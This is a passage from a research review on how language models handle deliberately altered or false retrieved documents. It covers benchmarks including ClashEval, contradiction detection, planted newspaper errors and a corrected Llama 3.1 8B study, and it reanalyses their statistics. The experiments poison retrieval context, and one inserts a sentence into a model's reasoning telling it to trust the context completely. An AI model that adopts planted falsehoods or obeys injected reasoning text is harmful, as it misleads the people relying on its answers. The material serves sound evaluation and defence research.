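Giving GPT-3.5 the discriminator's list of altered passages, instead of having it make its own, raised accuracy on the test set by 4.2, 3.8 and 4.4 points over the ordinary prompt at the three false shares. GPT-3.5's own list raised it by only 0.6, 0.6 and 2.6 points. With the discriminator's list, the break-even point rose from about 26% to about 30% of all passages. Above that, GPT-3.5 was still more accurate without documents, partly because the discriminator missed about a third of the altered passages.

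The list also added 3.1 points when none of the passages were false. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the changed prompt, or from GPT-3.5 relying more on documents when told they are sound.

On MacNoise, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prompt. With 15% of the passages false, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the Natural Questions sample rose from 28.5% to 36.3% when it was prompted to list the false passages itself, even though most of the passages it flagged were not false. Using the discriminator's list, which had precision close to 98%, raised accuracy by only another 0.8 points. A warning about false passages may make a model more careful with all the passages, including those it fails to flag.

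### Contradictions among retrieved documents

A model can notice that two passages conflict without being able to tell which is false. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested this simpler ability with newer models. They took sets of documents from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several documents, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to write contradictions into some of them. A contradiction could be within one document, between two, or conditional on a third. In a conditional contradiction, one document might say that the Smith family vacations in the tropics every winter and another that they ski every winter. These conflict only if a third says that they take one vacation a year.

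The models read the whole set in one prompt, because checking every pair among 20 documents would take 190 separate comparisons. They had to answer whether the set contained conflicting information, either directly or after thinking step by step. Of the 1,867 sets, 62.5% contained a contradiction. The results, in percent:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Found between two documents | Found within one document |
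|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, direct | 53.9 | 90.1 | 29.6 | 56.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 71.0 | 95.1 | 56.6 | 83.1 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, direct | 39.5 | 91.3 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 57.8 | 94.8 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 67.9 | 91.6 | 53.5 | 89.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 49.7 | 98.7 | 19.8 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
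| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 38.0 | 81.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 48.2 | 69.9 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 22.5 |

A program that always answered yes would have been 62.5% accurate, and only two of the eight combinations did better. Thinking step by step helped both Claude models but cut Llama 3.3 70B's recall from 53.5% to 19.8%.

These models flagged too little, while GPT-3.5 flagged too much. The instructions probably contributed to this difference. The GPT-3.5 prompt suggested that some passages were false and showed a list of altered ones, whereas Gokul and colleagues asked only whether the documents conflicted.

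Precision was also high partly because many of the sets contained contradictions. Claude 3 Sonnet's best result implies a false alarm rate of about 5%. At the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would have been 56% instead of 95% if only 10% of the sets had contained a contradiction.

The models were better at detecting contradictions between documents than within one. The placement of the conflicting documents affected some models. With the direct prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was 18.8 points higher when the two documents were far apart, but thinking step by step reduced this difference to 0.7 points. Most models also found contradictions more easily when they concerned an important sentence of the document.

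People missed some of the contradictions too. Two annotators checked 100 examples of the first two kinds and marked 84 as contradictory. The researchers then judged the other 16 to be contradictory as well. One of the 16 had a sentence stating that a basketball player entered his league's all-time top five scorers on a certain date, followed by a sentence stating that he did not.

The conditional contradictions are less reliable test items, because the annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40. In one published example, the first two documents are identical descriptions of a painter, so a third document cannot make them incompatible, though the duplication may be a copying error. A model that found no conflict in such a set would be marked wrong for what may be the right answer.

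Classifying and locating the contradictions was harder. When a set was known to contain a contradiction, the best model named the right type 40.1% of the time, which is below the 42.1% it would have scored by always answering "within one document". To locate a contradiction, a model had to list the documents involved. Its score was the number of documents on both its list and the true list, divided by the number on at least one of them. With the direct prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.7% when told the type of contradiction and 54.7% when not told. The best score without being told the type was 62.4%, by Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning.

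### Errors that need outside knowledge

By 2026, much stronger models still missed many errors in single articles, where they had no other document for comparison. In June of that year, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, of the newspaper company Nikkei, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two smaller models on Japanese newspaper articles (*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*). They sorted 234 published corrections by type, then planted similar errors in 1,100 articles and left another 100 unchanged. The errors included wrong names, wrong dates, words with the opposite meaning, and numbers with the wrong unit or size. The researchers changed every occurrence of a word in an article, so a later mention could not reveal the edit.

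The models had to mark the exact words that were wrong. The F1 score in this table combines precision and recall, and it is low if either is low.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, six examples in the prompt | 78.7 | 38.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B, six examples | 45.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B, trained on the task | 49.2 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 4 8B, six examples | 51.6 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
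| Gemma 4 8B, trained on the task | 56.7 | 21.1 | 30.8 |

Training on planted errors helped the small models, as it had helped FiD, but here the large model still did better. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the GPT-3.5 of 2023. The Nikkei team also used a language model to suggest the replacement names, so the names were probably less conspicuous than random ones.

The form of the question also affected the results. When GPT-5.4 had to copy out whole sentences containing errors instead of marking words, its recall rose to 46.1% but its precision fell to 41.7%.

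The researchers also labeled each planted error by what a reader would need to detect it. Both GPT-5.4 and the trained Qwen model did best on errors that conflicted with the surrounding text, which included many of the opposite-meaning errors. They did much worse on errors that required outside knowledge, which made up most of the test. For example, one error moved the 1994 World Cup from America to Brazil, which a reader could catch only by knowing where it took place.

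Wrong units and wrong orders of magnitude were an exception. The models found these errors fairly often, even when detecting them required outside knowledge. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that common sense is enough to catch many of them. For example, a reader who does not know the record for human body weight can still tell that it is not 635 grams.

Errors visible from the text were the easiest to detect in the Nikkei test, whereas contradictions within one document were the hardest for the models tested by Gokul and colleagues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. The Nikkei test compares internal conflicts with errors that require outside knowledge, using one article at a time. The earlier test compares them with conflicts between documents, using several documents in the prompt and older models.

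GPT-5.4 did far worse on real errors. On 147 cases taken from the newspaper's corrections, its F1 score for marking the wrong words was 16.9%, compared with 52.0% for planted errors. In one case, the newspaper had given a company's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million. The wrong figure looks plausible, and a model would be unlikely to know the right one unless it had seen the company's accounts. The newspaper's editors had also missed these errors before publication, and had probably already fixed the ones that were easiest to notice.

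## ClashEval: how large the error is and how sure the model was

The wrong figure in the Nikkei example, 30 million yen instead of 35 million, was only 14% too low. A capital of 35 yen would have been much easier to notice. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how much the size of an error matters by altering the same documents to different degrees, from slightly to absurdly wrong. It also recorded how confident each model was in its own answer before seeing the document.

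### One document, altered by different amounts

ClashEval has over 1,200 questions in six domains. GPT-4o wrote each question and its reference answer from a real page.

| Domain | Source | Questions | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | UpToDate, a medical reference site | 249 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| News | Associated Press, March 2024 | 238 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| Olympic records | Wikipedia | 191 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
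| Years | Wikipedia | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years |
| Names | Wikipedia | 200 | Slight, significant or comical |
| Locations | Wikipedia | 200 | Slight, significant or comical |

A slight change turns the name Bob Green into Rob Greene, a significant one into Bilgorn Grevalle, and a comical one into Blob Lawnface.

At least one reference answer is wrong. A published example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 meters in speed skating, a race that takes over twelve minutes.

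In the main test, the prompt contains a single document, so the share of false documents is either 0% or 100%. The standard prompt tells the model to use the retrieved context and does not warn it about errors. Wu and colleagues compared each answer with the document's value and with the answer the model gave without the document. They did not count how often models flagged an error, so the results measure how often models adopt errors rather than detect them.

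### How often models gave up a right answer

The first three columns of figures cover questions that the model answered correctly without a document and was then asked again with a false one. The last column covers questions that it first answered wrongly without a document and was then asked again with a correct one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the false answer | Neither | Took the right answer from a correct document |
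|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

In ClashEval, only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's headline result attributes this to models in general. Claude Opus did so about half as often as GPT-4o, even though the two models answered about as many questions correctly without documents (46.3% and 46.7%) and used correct documents equally well. The difference must therefore come from how they handle a conflict between a document and their own knowledge.

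The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus. These are half the adoption rates in the table, apparently because the calculation divides by the number of questions in both groups combined. Its accuracy figures, 61.5% for GPT-4o and 74.3% for Claude Opus, are the average of the table's first and last columns. That average gives equal weight to cases where only the model is right and cases where only the document is right. If the document were wrong in only 10% of these cases, GPT-4o would score 85% and Claude Opus 87%. If it were wrong in 90%, they would score 38% and 62%, so the choice between these two models matters much more when false documents are common.

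Wu and colleagues also added four more documents on similar subjects to the prompt. If those four were accurate, the share of false documents fell from 100% to 20%. GPT-4o's adoption rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and Claude Opus's from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Claude Opus also took the answer from a correct document less often, in 77.8% of cases instead of 90.1%. Averaged over both groups of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 63% to 70% and Claude Opus's fell from about 75% to 70%. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra documents contradicted the error or only distracted the models from it.

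### Small errors get through more often

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, then gave these answers with one:

| Dose in the document | Factor | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | Unaltered | 30 mg |
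| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the extreme doses but adopted 45 mg, which is 50% above the true maximum. When it rejected a false dose, it went back to its own answer, which was also wrong. The 60.8% covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so it excludes this one.

Across the benchmark, models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from the reference answer. Claude Opus adopted false values 30% less often than GPT-4o when the errors were equally large.

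Some of the larger errors were obviously impossible. One altered document said a congressman became a committee chairman in 2053, and GPT-4o gave its closed-book answer, 1975, instead. The comical names may also have hinted at the true ones. When a document gave a man's birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o correctly answered Simferopol, although its closed-book answer had been Kharkiv. It may have guessed the city from the distorted name or from other details in the document.

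*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model checks a proposed answer instead of reading a document. The model replaced wrong answers in 75% of trials when they were plausible, 93% when they were less plausible and 99% when they were unrelated to the question. These rates are high partly because the model was asked to check the answer, so ClashEval's adoption rates are a poor guide to how well models would catch subtle errors when asked to audit documents.

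### How sure the model was of its own answer

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens in its closed-book answer. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the average corresponds to a probability of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

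Wu and colleagues then compared this confidence with the adoption rate for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose token probabilities they could obtain. The more confident a model was, the less often it adopted the document's answer, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. At these slopes, a rise in confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 goes with a fall in adoption of 4 to 18 percentage points.

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Llama 3's closed-book answers had an average probability of 0.73, but only 22.8% of them were right. GPT-4o's average probability was lower, at 0.68, although 46.7% of its answers were right.

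*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested whether newer models defend well-known facts better than obscure ones. It divided 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, into three equal groups by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects, a rough proxy for the models' confidence. The models then saw a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, either just before the question or after they had answered it. In a separate test of 100 questions, the models were prompted to use their own knowledge instead of the document. The table shows how often they adopted the false answer, in percent.

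| Model | Sentence only: obscure | Sentence only: well known | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: well known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

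When the models saw only the false sentence and the question, how well known the fact was mattered little, except for Llama 4 Maverick. Once the models had given their own answer, it made a clear difference for every model except Gemini. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the instruction to use their own knowledge had by far the largest effect.

These rates don't show that the 2026 models accept false statements more readily than GPT-4o did. Without the false sentence, the 2026 models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer for the false one to replace. The scorer also searched the replies for matching names, so it may have counted a reply as accepting the false name when the reply mentioned that name only to reject it.

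### Choosing between two answers by their probability

Wu and colleagues corrected some of the models' mistakes by asking each question with and without the document and keeping the answer with the higher average token probability.

This comparison favors the document, because answers copied from a document almost always have very high probabilities. An improved version compares each probability's percentile instead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80, which is higher than 75% of its closed-book answers. It gives the document's answer 0.95, which is higher than only 30% of its answers with documents. The first version would choose the document's answer, while the percentile version would choose the model's own.

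This table shows the results in percent. The last four columns show twice the paper's bias figures, so that each rate covers only the questions on which that mistake was possible.

| Model | Accuracy: no correction | Accuracy: raw probabilities | Accuracy: percentiles | False answers adopted: before | False answers adopted: with percentiles | Right documents overruled: before | Right documents overruled: with percentiles |
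|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 69.3 | 75.4 | 61 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 63 | 22 | 6 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 53 | 22 | 4 | 38 |

The probabilities do contain useful information. Replacing randomly chosen answers with closed-book ones, often enough to overrule the same share of correct documents, gave 57.5% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the percentile method.

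But the method also overrules many more correct documents, especially with Llama 3. Using percentiles gives the model and the document roughly equal weight, which suits a test that weights true and false documents equally. If nearly all the documents were correct, the correction would cause more errors than it fixed.

The method also can't help when the model doesn't know the answer. If the document gives 45 mg of olanzapine and the model's own answer is 20 mg, the method can only choose between two wrong doses. ClashEval's accuracy measure leaves out such questions because it covers only cases where either the document or the model is right. With altered documents, a method that always chose GPT-4o's own answer when it was right would answer about 47% of all the questions correctly, and only 9% of those about the news.

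In October 2026, Pham and Tran tested the correction on all 10,942 combinations of question and document, including these questions. The document was altered in 89% of the combinations. The scores are again right answers minus wrong ones, this time in percent.

| Model and method | All | Unaltered documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 |
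| Llama 3.1 8B, probability correction | −55.9 | 76.6 | −72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, plain prompt | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, probability correction | −47.7 | 87.8 | −65.1 |

The correction helped Qwen slightly but made Llama much worse. With the plain prompt, Llama had declined to answer about a fifth of the questions with altered documents, and the correction may have led it to answer some of these incorrectly instead.

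Pham and Tran's own method has the model write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each statement is, and lets the operator specify how often the documents are right. On ClashEval it scored −29.1 with Llama and −22.5 with Qwen, well above the plain prompt. But it too depends on the model's knowledge. On housing law questions, 60% of which the model got wrong on its own, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, while the plain prompt scored 11.4.

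### Asking for the document's answer and the model's own

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a five-step prompt called context-driven decomposition. The model states the answer implied by the document, states its own answer, compares the two, identifies the claim that causes any conflict and checks it against established facts, and then gives a final answer.

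The experiments ran between January and March 2026, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the most extreme test, each of 500 questions came with a single document stating a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Gemini answered 15.0% of the questions correctly with a standard RAG prompt and 62.0% with decomposition. It was not tested on these questions without documents, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers the misconceptions caused. The wrong answers may also include refusals and hedged replies.

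The main test used 2,250 questions and claims, each with an original and an altered document. It had more controls, including a prompt that told Gemini to favor well-established facts when the document conflicted with them. The results with altered documents, in percent correct, were:

| Prompt | Swapped names | Logical contradictions | Shifted dates | Distracting evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
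| No document | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard RAG | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Warning about conflicts | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Decomposition | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

On swapped names, accuracy was 58.4% with standard RAG, 79.3% with the warning, and 88.0% with decomposition. The warning alone produced about 70% of the total gain. On shifted dates and distracting evidence, the differences between the three RAG prompts were within sampling error.

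A longer prompt with five irrelevant steps, such as restating the question, averaged 40.1%, so the gain did not come just from writing more. Answers in the wrong format may explain some of that low score.

Gemini answered more questions correctly with an altered document (63.0%) than with no document (44.7%). Many of the altered documents probably still contained enough evidence for the right answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If so, Gemini could have rejected an error by reading the rest of the text, without already knowing the answer.

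With unaltered documents, decomposition lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. If these rates stay the same as the share of altered documents changes, decomposition beats standard RAG only when that share is above about 54%.

The gains were smaller on Anthropic's models, at 2.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.6 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. Gemini had written the altered documents, and its errors may have been less convincing to other models. With standard RAG, the Claude models already scored between 76% and 79%.

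The Claude models' answers also seem to depend less on the written reasoning steps. When the researchers inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the reasoning, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed. The sentence is partly an instruction, so Gemini may simply have followed it.

Another limitation is that the model states its "own" answer after seeing the document, which may have influenced that answer. Pham and Tran provide better evidence that stating stored knowledge helps, because they looked separately at questions the model could answer without documents. Their contexts were lists of facts from Wikidata, a public database. When the context was wrong, Qwen answered 8.2% of these questions correctly with a plain prompt and 67.0% after writing notes on what it knew. Llama's accuracy rose from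 12.0% to 32.2%.

They also prompted each model to report whether the context conflicted with its own knowledge, which gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Across all questions, Qwen flagged a conflict for 76.9% of wrong contexts and 12.7% of correct ones, while Llama flagged one for 45.6% of wrong contexts and 14.2% of correct ones. If only 10% of contexts were wrong, about 60% of the conflicts Qwen flagged would be false alarms.

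## Zero to three altered passages given to Llama 3.1 8B

Fasolino gave a model three passages at a time, whereas ClashEval's main test used a single document. The software tried to alter none, one, two or all of the three, so the share of false passages in a prompt could range from 0% to 100%. It logged every edit it made, which was essential because it often made fewer edits than Fasolino had requested.

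The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to about four bits per parameter, which runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For each question, retrieval software searched 19,597 evidence sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote because the FEVER sentences were often too terse. The prompt included the three closest passages and told the model to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". Of the 49 questions, 37 were distinct and 12 were repeats. Most were about well-known subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower.

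Fasolino ran each of the 49 questions with every combination of three editing rules (name swaps, number changes and negations), three requested numbers of edits and three random draws, giving 1,323 answers. Four control conditions of 147 answers each bring the total to 1,911. The results come from the revised study of September 2026 and replace those of a faulty first version.

### Requested and applied shares

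Many FEVER sentences contain no name or number for the rules to change. This table gives the average number of passages each rule altered and the resulting share of false passages across all three rules.

| Passages requested | Requested share | Name swaps | Number changes | Negations | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 36% |
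| 3 | 100% | 1.59 | 1.31 | 1.92 | 54% |

When the software was set to alter all three passages, the negation rule altered all three in 37% of cases, the name rule in 29% and the number rule in only 6%. Fasolino groups the answers by the number of passages actually altered. A chart based on requested shares would label prompts "100% false" when, on average, barely half of their passages were false.

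### What happened as more passages were false

The fooled rate is the percentage of the model's correct answers with unaltered passages that it lost when passages were altered. An abstention counts as a loss. Adoption and abstention are percentages of all answers in each table row.

| Passages altered | Answers | Fooled rate | 95% interval | Adoption | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 1.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
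| 1 | 511 | 35.7 | 25.0 to 47.6 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0 | 40.1 to 66.5 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0 | 51.5 to 92.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The first row contains the cases in which a rule found nothing to edit. The model lost only one correct answer there, so rerunning the same prompt causes almost no losses by itself. When one passage was altered, the model lost more than a third of its correct answers, even though the other two passages were still true. Those two may not have contained the answer.

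Adoption of the planted errors can fall while accuracy keeps falling, because a model can stop giving the correct answer without repeating the false one. With all three passages altered, the model did not commit to an answer in 66 of 105 responses and repeated a planted value in only 16. Fasolino suggests that the model becomes less likely to assert anything, including the planted error, once the whole context is false.

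However, the fall in adoption from 23.5% to 15.2% is weak evidence for this. Sampling error could produce a fall of about this size even if every answer were independent, and the answers are not independent because the same questions recur.

The mix of editing rules also changed. The published percentages imply that the 105 answers in the last row came from 42 name swaps, 9 number changes and 54 negations. The scorer almost never counted Llama as adopting a negation (1.1% of the time, against 15.2% for each of the other rules), partly because it looks for an explicit negative word and can miss a reversed meaning. Negations account for about half of the last row but 30% to 40% of the row before it. If each rule's adoption rate had stayed the same between the two rows, this change in the mix would have lowered overall adoption to about 19.5%, accounting for half of the observed fall.

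Adoption of false names fell from 38% to 14%, while adoption of false numbers rose from 32% to 100% (nine of nine answers). Some name swaps may have replaced the subject of the question. If none of the passages still mentions the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model restricted to those passages has good reason to decline a question about it.

### Abstention is a poor sign of detection

Abstention doubled as the number of altered passages rose from zero to three, but this may not mean that the model detected the errors. The first version of the study recommended abstention as an easy-to-use warning signal, and the new data give little support for that recommendation.

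Of the 139 answers that repeated a planted value, 80 (57.6%) also declined to commit to an answer. Such a response might report that the passages place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and then call the information insufficient. It counts as an abstention, but it still gives the reader the false value with no indication that it is false.

Abstention is also a poor sign that a passage has been altered. Llama declined to answer 42% of the prompts with at least one altered passage and 31% of those with none. If a system treated every abstention as a warning, 74% of its warnings would be right. Warnings issued at random would be right 68% of the time, because 68% of the prompts contained an altered passage.

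Fasolino did not count how often the model explicitly flagged an error, so the study gives no detection rate. In other settings, models detect many errors without abstaining. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models tax problems containing contradictory statements. The four most accurate models abstained on 0% to 15% of these problems while solving them, but flagged 75% to 83% when asked to check the input instead. Abstention rates therefore understated the models' ability to detect errors in that experiment, but high rates in Fasolino's study could overstate it.

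Better evidence on what makes Llama abstain comes from Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, who used the same model in the same 4-bit format. Each question came with five passages. In one condition none of them contained the answer, and in another one of the five gave a false answer. The prompt told the model to abstain if the context was insufficient. These are the percentages of questions that Llama answered anyway, although abstaining was the only correct response in either condition:

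| Questions and prompt | No passage has an answer | One passage has a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, told to abstain if unsure | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Natural Questions, told to reason first | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| HotpotQA, told to abstain if unsure | 0.9 | 27.9 |
| HotpotQA, told to reason first | 0.0 | 30.9 |

Llama almost always declined to answer when the passages contained nothing that looked like an answer, but declined far less often when they contained a false answer. Reasoning step by step about whether the context was sufficient made no real difference. Setiawan explains that the prompt has the model judge whether it has enough information, and a false passage does supply enough. On HotpotQA, a swapped name may have broken the link between passages and made the error easier to notice.

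This also explains why false passages lowered abstention in Setiawan's experiment but raised it in Fasolino's. Setiawan added a false answer to passages that contained no answer, whereas Fasolino altered passages that often contained a usable one, and some of the edits probably removed it.

Comparing answers with a model's stored knowledge catches more errors. Setiawan also had each model answer without documents and made the system abstain if a confident closed-book answer differed from the answer based on the passages. Across three small models and both sets of questions, this cut the share of questions answered despite a false passage from 41.6% to 13.3%. But it also discarded about half of the correct answers that the models had given from true passages.

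### The error in the first version

The first version of Fasolino's study specified the false share *p* as a fraction and converted it into a number of passages with this formula, which rounds down but never goes below one:

*m* = max(1, ⌊3*p*⌋)

This gives one passage for both *p* = 0 and *p* = 1/3. The four levels described as zero, one, two and three altered passages were therefore attempts to alter one, one, two and three, so the baseline that was supposed to have no errors contained some.

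A reviewer noticed that the baseline looked wrong. In 147 pairs of answers, 115 were correct in the unaltered condition and only 102 in the supposedly identical baseline. In 15 pairs, only one of the two answers was correct, and 14 of those correct answers came from the unaltered condition. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand experiments. Some of the baseline answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid.

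The new software takes the number of altered passages directly and checks that the two prompts are identical when that number is zero. Llama still worded its answers differently in 11.6% of these identical pairs because its settings allow some randomness, but accuracy was nearly the same (115 correct answers against 114).

Fasolino withdraws four claims from the first version:

- The row labeled as having no errors was a valid baseline, and random variation explained the lost answers in it.
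- Altering all the passages cut accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%. This drop included the gap of 8.5 points that already existed at the false baseline.
- Name swaps did the most damage and negations the least. In the new data the fooled rates are 40.1% for name swaps, 37.4% for number changes and 26.6% for negations, but every difference between two rules is within sampling error when the same questions are compared. The rules also altered different numbers of passages.
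- The model made fewer unsupported statements under attack. The first version called an answer unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages. It counted all abstentions as supported, so the rate fell as abstentions rose. An answer copied from an altered passage also counted as supported.

Fasolino also withdraws the advice to retrieve more passages as a defense, since every experiment used three.

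### What the passages were worth

Three of the control conditions measured how much Llama gained from the passages in the first place, in percent:

| Context | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passages | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Llama answered three more of the 49 questions correctly without passages than with unaltered ones. This gap is too small to show that retrieval was harmful, but retrieval clearly added little. The model lost some correct answers because the search had missed the relevant text. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

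Irrelevant passages had a much larger effect. Llama abstained all 147 times, although it could answer most of the same questions from its own knowledge. Fasolino concludes that the model always follows the instruction to answer only from the context, so the passages replace its stored knowledge instead of competing with it.

This is the most likely explanation, but the controls do not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the condition without passages also changed the instruction. A cleaner test would give the model irrelevant passages and let it use its own knowledge.

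Passages can also make a model lose correct answers without any planted errors. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters lost 51.2% of the answers it already knew when it received ordinary search results, and 41.6% even when the passages contained the right answer. The wording of the instruction matters more for some models than for others. *Task Matters* (2025) compared an instruction to "Try to answer based on" the context with one that the model "MUST strictly and exclusively use" it. Mistral-7B performed about equally well with both, while OLMo-7B did much worse with the strict one.

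The claim that Llama always follows the passages is also less certain when they are false. With all three altered, 28% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Many of these edits probably changed a part of the passage that did not contain the answer, but Llama may have used its own knowledge in some cases.

If Fasolino is right about the instruction, the fooled rate mostly measures how a model behaves when it is not allowed to use what it knows. Llama could have recognized many of these errors from its stored knowledge, but the prompt discouraged it from answering on that basis. A different prompt could give a very different fooled rate, since an instruction to use stored knowledge sharply reduced adoption for some models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

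### Whether the rising fooled rate can be trusted

The requested number of edits was the same for every question, but the number applied depended on what the passages contained. Because the main table groups answers by applied edits, its rows cover different mixes of questions.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients in a trial switch treatments. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) describes a trial of breathing support in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched, some because they were getting worse. Regrouping patients by the treatment they received would compare groups that differ in how ill they were, so researchers usually compare the groups to which patients were originally assigned. Departures from the assigned condition were far more common in Fasolino's experiment, where 76% of the requests for three altered passages produced fewer.

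The questions differed between rows. Llama abstained 31.3% of the time in the row with no alterations, compared with 12.2% in the control with unaltered passages, although the passages were true in both. The fooled rate of 0.4% in the no-alteration row can only mean that Llama lost one of 223 to 285 correct answers, so it had originally answered between 53% and 68% of those cases correctly. For cases with at least one alteration, it had originally answered 82% to 89% correctly. Passages that the rules could edit were evidently easier to answer from. Setiawan also found that, with true passages, the models' accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.6 points higher for questions whose passages the software could alter than for the rest.

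The fooled rate excludes questions the model got wrong from the start, which removes part of this difference. It can't remove all of it, since some correct answers may be easier to change than others.

Fasolino's data should allow a fairer comparison, which Fasolino does not report. There appear to be 35 combinations of question and rule in which the software could alter all three passages, each run three times, which gives the 105 answers in the last row. The software could also have altered only one or two passages for these combinations, so comparing their fooled rates at one, two and three alterations would hold the questions and rules fixed.

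The last row also covers only 37 questions. Its interval runs from 51.5% to 92.0%, and even that may be too narrow. Fasolino calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from these questions and measuring how much the result varies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested such intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and found that they understate the uncertainty when there are few questions. The intervals for one and three altered passages do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase between them. The interval for two overlaps with both.

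The evidence that altered passages make Llama lose correct answers is stronger than the evidence for exactly how fast the losses grow as more passages are altered. The model lost more than a third of its correct answers when one passage was changed, but almost none when the prompt stayed the same. That difference is far too large to be random variation.

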